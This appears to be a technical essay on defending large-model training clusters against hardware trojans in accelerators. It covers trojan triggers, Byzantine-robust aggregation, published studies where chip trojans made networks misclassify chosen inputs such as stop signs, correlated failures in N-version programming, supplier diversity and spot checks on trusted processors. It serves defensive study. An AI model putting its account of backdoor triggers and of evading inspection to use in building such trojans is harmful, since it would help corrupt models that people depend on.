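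Nicely took a long time to suspect the processor, even though he had a 486 to compare it against. An earlier error had appeared in June, when his count of primes disagreed with a published figure. He then found a bug in his compiler and believed for a while that it explained everything. Later he suspected the circuits that connect the processor to other components. Intel estimated that only one in 8.77 billion random divisions went wrong, so the fault rarely showed up in ordinary use.

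His program checked each reciprocal by calculating it a second time with very long integers. For the bad pair of primes, the second answer was also wrong, though by less. The integer software apparently still used the flawed floating-point hardware in places. Repeating a calculation by a different method is therefore a weak safeguard if both methods use the same faulty circuit.

A simpler check worked on the flawed chip itself. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, multiplying the answer by 3,145,727 and subtracting the result from 4,195,835 should give 0, but a flawed Pentium gave 256. The check caught the error because the flaw was in division and multiplication was sound. With a deliberate trojan, an operator cannot assume that the circuits used for checking are sound. Nicely advised doing critical work twice, preferably with different processors, operating systems and software.

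### What sets the trojan off

A trojan in every chip does not have to act in all of them at once, so how much a robust rule can help depends on what activates the trojan. The cases in this table are inferred from how the rules work, not from experiments.

| Trigger | Replicas affected in one step | Robust rule | Replay on the same kind of chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step count or weights | All | No protection | Repeats the error |
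| Date or time | All | No protection | May differ if run later |
| Particular data | Those that process the data | Can help if they are a minority | Repeats the error |
| Activation in selected chips | Those that contain these chips | Ordinary Byzantine case | Can reveal the error |

In data-parallel training, all replicas reach the same step together and with the same weights, so a trojan triggered by the step or the weights acts on all of them at once. If it does obvious damage, the loss rises and engineers investigate. When they replay the step, the failure recurs at the same point and the hashes from all copies match. That pattern normally indicates a software bug, so the engineers could spend months investigating the wrong cause, as Nicely did.

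A data trigger is different because each replica processes different text. Take the 405-billion-parameter example, with 128 replicas that each process about 16 texts per step. If one text in 1,000 contains the trigger, the chance that a replica receives at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

On average, two replicas are then affected at each step, and a robust rule can limit their influence. If one text in 100 contains the trigger, about 19 replicas are affected. At roughly one text in 24, honest replicas are no longer a majority.

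Clusters with fewer, larger replicas are more exposed. If eight replicas split the same batch, each processes about 250 texts, and a trigger that appears in one text per 1,000 has a 22% chance of reaching any given replica. In about a quarter of steps, the trigger would reach three or more replicas, which is more than Krum tolerates. In about 8% of steps, it would reach at least half of them.

The rule can remove only errors large enough to stand out from gradient noise, so a small bias that recurs whenever the trigger appears can still build up. The long-term guarantee for worker momentum also assumes that the same workers stay Byzantine, so it does not apply here, where the affected replicas change from step to step.

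When every chip carries the same trojan, a robust aggregation rule has an advantage over replay. Replay runs the same data on several chips, so a trigger in that data sets off the trojan in all of them and their corrupted gradients match. A robust rule compares gradients from replicas that processed different data, most of which may not have contained the trigger.

In the last case, every chip contains the trojan, but the attacker has switched it on in only a few. Here f counts only the replicas with an active trojan, and the usual guarantees apply. The attacker could still switch it on in more chips later, so an operator cannot infer a safe limit on f from past behaviour.

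In sliced aggregation, the accelerators that produce the gradients also run the rule that combines them, so a trojan could alter the result after a correct comparison. Running the rule on trusted processors would prevent that, but it would not help if all the gradients contained the same error.

### Trojans in neural-network hardware

Two small-scale studies show that hardware trojans can change what a neural network does. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) used seven-layer image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the case that needed the least alteration, changing 0.03% of the neurons in one layer, or about two out of 5,880, was enough on average to make the network misclassify a chosen image without changing its answers on the ordinary test images. They described possible circuits but did not report a test on a manufactured chip.

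In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) added a trojan to a commercial accelerator design and used it on a traffic-sign model. Inside the accelerator, the trojan replaced 30 of the model's parameters, or 0.069% of the total, which implies a model of only about 43,000 parameters. The altered model misclassified stop signs as right-of-way signs when a pattern covered 6.25% of the image. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not change its speed.

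Warnecke and colleagues also explain that inspection is difficult because one standard method compares a circuit with a clean version, and no clean version exists if the designer or a supplier added the trojan. They point out that an attacker could put such a trojan into every vehicle and activate it only in selected ones.

Both studies concern inference, in which a trained network processes new inputs. In training, a wrong result also changes the weights that every later step uses, and neither study measured that effect. Training may partly adapt the weights to a consistent hardware error, so that the finished model behaves differently on clean chips. An operator could look for this by running the same tests on another make of chip.

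### Whether different designs fail independently

The obvious remedy for a shared flaw is to use different designs. Shoker (2016) makes the general point in *Exploiting Universal Redundancy* that a fault common to all replicas can make them fail together, which leaves the extra copies useless. Most evidence on whether different designs fail separately comes from software.

In the classic experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to separately write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

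The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program.

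Several students had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one forgot the case in which the angle is 180 degrees. Students at different universities also shared mistakes, so separating the teams had not prevented them.

Diversity is still useful despite these results. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right on all one million inputs. Knight and Leveson objected to assuming that the programs fail independently when calculating how reliable such a vote is, and they cautioned that their result came from a single problem.

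*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the initial tests. In 429 cases, two or more of those 48 failed on the same input, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

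Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. About 68% of possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their own experiment came from ambiguity. Either way, companies that design chips to meet the same standard could make the same mistakes.

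Researchers are doing similar work on the software that keeps replicas in agreement. Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026), in *PatchyBFT*, note that most Byzantine-tolerant systems run one implementation on every machine, so a single bug could affect more machines than the system tolerates. They used language models to rewrite parts of two Byzantine-tolerant implementations and one that tolerates only crashes, and could change up to 65% of the code. They say it is an open question whether the rewritten versions fail independently. Different code is weak evidence of independence, because measures of how much programs differ do not show whether they fail together (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026).

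*System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (Sheikh, Shoker and Esteves-Veríssimo, 2023) proposes running each replica on a different type of processor core and replacing the cores from time to time, but leaves testing to future work. The cores would all be built in the reprogrammable part of a single chip, so despite their different designs they would still depend on one piece of silicon from one fab.

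Two honest design teams may misunderstand the same requirement, but they have no reason to insert the same trojan. Using chips from two suppliers should therefore protect better against a trojan at one of them than these experiments suggest, unless the same attacker reaches both.

### Dividing replicas among suppliers

If one supplier's chips all carry a trojan, the Byzantine fraction is that supplier's share of the replicas. With two equal suppliers, that share is one half, and no rule can identify the honest half. With three equal suppliers, it is one third. The table shows the result for 120 replicas when one supplier is bad. The third column gives f/(n − 2f), the lower limit on the robustness coefficient κ.

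| Equal suppliers | Bad replicas | Lowest possible κ | Krum's condition met | Bulyan's condition met |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | No guarantee | No | No |
| 3 | 40 | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 30 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 24 | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |

Three suppliers provide an honest majority but little protection. With κ = 1, the worst-case squared error equals the variance between honest replicas. If the batch size equals the gradient noise scale, that error is 120 times the squared length of the true gradient. Worker momentum of 0.9 reduces the ratio to about 6, and 0.99 reduces it to about 0.6, which is too small to reverse the gradient.

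Unequal shares increase the risk, because a supplier with half of the replicas can defeat every aggregation rule, however many others provide the rest. Small clusters are vulnerable even when the shares are nearly equal. Eight replicas from three suppliers divide into groups of three, three and two, but Krum tolerates only two bad replicas out of eight, so a trojan from either of the larger suppliers would exceed its limit.

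The arithmetic also requires that no replica mix chips from different suppliers. One bad chip can spoil a whole replica, so if each 128-chip replica contained one chip from the compromised supplier, all the replicas could be Byzantine. Mixing suppliers within a replica therefore removes the protection, even though it looks like diversification. With expert parallelism, the same condition applies to each complete set of experts.

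Counting brands may overstate the number of independent suppliers. Clements and Lao describe how several companies contribute to a modern chip, including design houses, fabs, vendors of ready-made circuit blocks and makers of design software. Two competing accelerators could come from the same fab or contain the same purchased block, and their brands would then count as one supplier for any trojan inserted there.

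Sliced aggregation needs the same separation. If each chip aggregates one slice and a third of the chips are bad, the attacker controls a third of the result directly. The operator could give every slice to three chips, one from each supplier, and take the answer that at least two return. In the 405-billion-parameter example, this would raise each chip's incoming traffic per step from 12.7 GB to about 38 GB. At 400 gigabits per second, the transfer would take three quarters of a second instead of a quarter.

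The coordinate-wise median suits this arrangement. With an odd number of replicas, it only compares values and returns one of them, so healthy chips of different types should agree to the last bit. The trimmed mean adds values, and different chips may round the sum differently.

Two suppliers are still better than one, because comparing their results can expose a problem even though neither can outvote the other. Suppose each supplies the chips for 60 replicas, and a trojan in one group shifts a parameter's gradient by one standard deviation of the noise in a single replica. The shift is hard to see in any one replica, but the difference between the two group averages has only √(2/60) ≈ 0.18 times as much noise, so the shift is more than five times the standard deviation of that difference. Averaging the comparison over 100 steps would reveal a shift a tenth as large. A trusted machine could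 then repeat a disputed operation to find out which supplier was wrong, as the referee does in *Verde*.

### Small checks on trusted chips

If no second supplier is available, an operator could use a small number of trusted processors, perhaps older or slower ones from another fab, to check some of the work with Freivalds' test.

Moving the data is the main obstacle to checking every product. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 0.34 milliseconds at 400 trillion operations per second. The two inputs and the result take up about 100 megabytes in BF16, and sending them over a 400-gigabit link takes 2 milliseconds. Checking every product would therefore take about six times as long as computing it, so the operator would have to check a sample.

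The example cluster does the equivalent of about 286 million such products per step. Checking one in 1,000 would send about 29 terabytes to the trusted processors each step. If a step takes six seconds, receiving that data would require around 100 machines with 400-gigabit links. Each machine would need about one trillion operations per second to run 20 random tests on every sampled product, which a server processor can handle.

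If the trojan corrupted one product in a million, the sample would include a corrupted one about every three or four steps. The accelerators would have to commit to their results before learning which ones the operator would check. A trojan that corrupted only a few products in the whole run would probably escape detection.

The test also shows only that the result matches the inputs the checker received. An accelerator could correctly multiply the wrong matrices. The trusted processors therefore need their own copy of the weights and must confirm that each activation matrix came from the previous operation. Other calculations, such as the optimizer's update, need separate checks.

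Such a checker, with its own copy of the weights, might detect a trojan like the one in *Evil from Within* before anyone used the trigger pattern. The accelerator in that study used altered parameters whenever it ran the target model, so its intermediate results should have differed slightly on ordinary images too.

The checker has to ignore small rounding differences, because healthy chips of different types may add numbers in a different order or keep more digits along the way. Shoker suggests accepting results that differ by no more than an amount agreed in advance, but such a tolerance can also cause errors. Small differences in precision had made correct programs look faulty in an earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson gave every student in theirs a function that compared numbers to limited precision. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which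 is not always equivalent at limited precision, and their programs failed on borderline cases.

Nicely could see the Pentium's error because he worked with 19 significant digits. The largest known error in a single division was about 0.006%, roughly a sixtieth of the largest rounding error in BF16. The right and wrong answers to 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 both round to 1.3359 in BF16. A flaw of that size would rarely matter in one BF16 result, but a trojan might repeat a small error in the same direction many times.

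Checking sums can catch some of these. If every value in a row of 4,096 values close to 1 shifts by 0.001 in the same direction, the sum changes by about 4, far more than the 0.1 or so that BF16 rounding usually adds. Errors that partly cancel could still stay below the tolerance. If the accelerators sent their 32-bit results before rounding, the tolerance could be much tighter, as it is for the checksums in AEGIS, but each check would require sending about a third more data.
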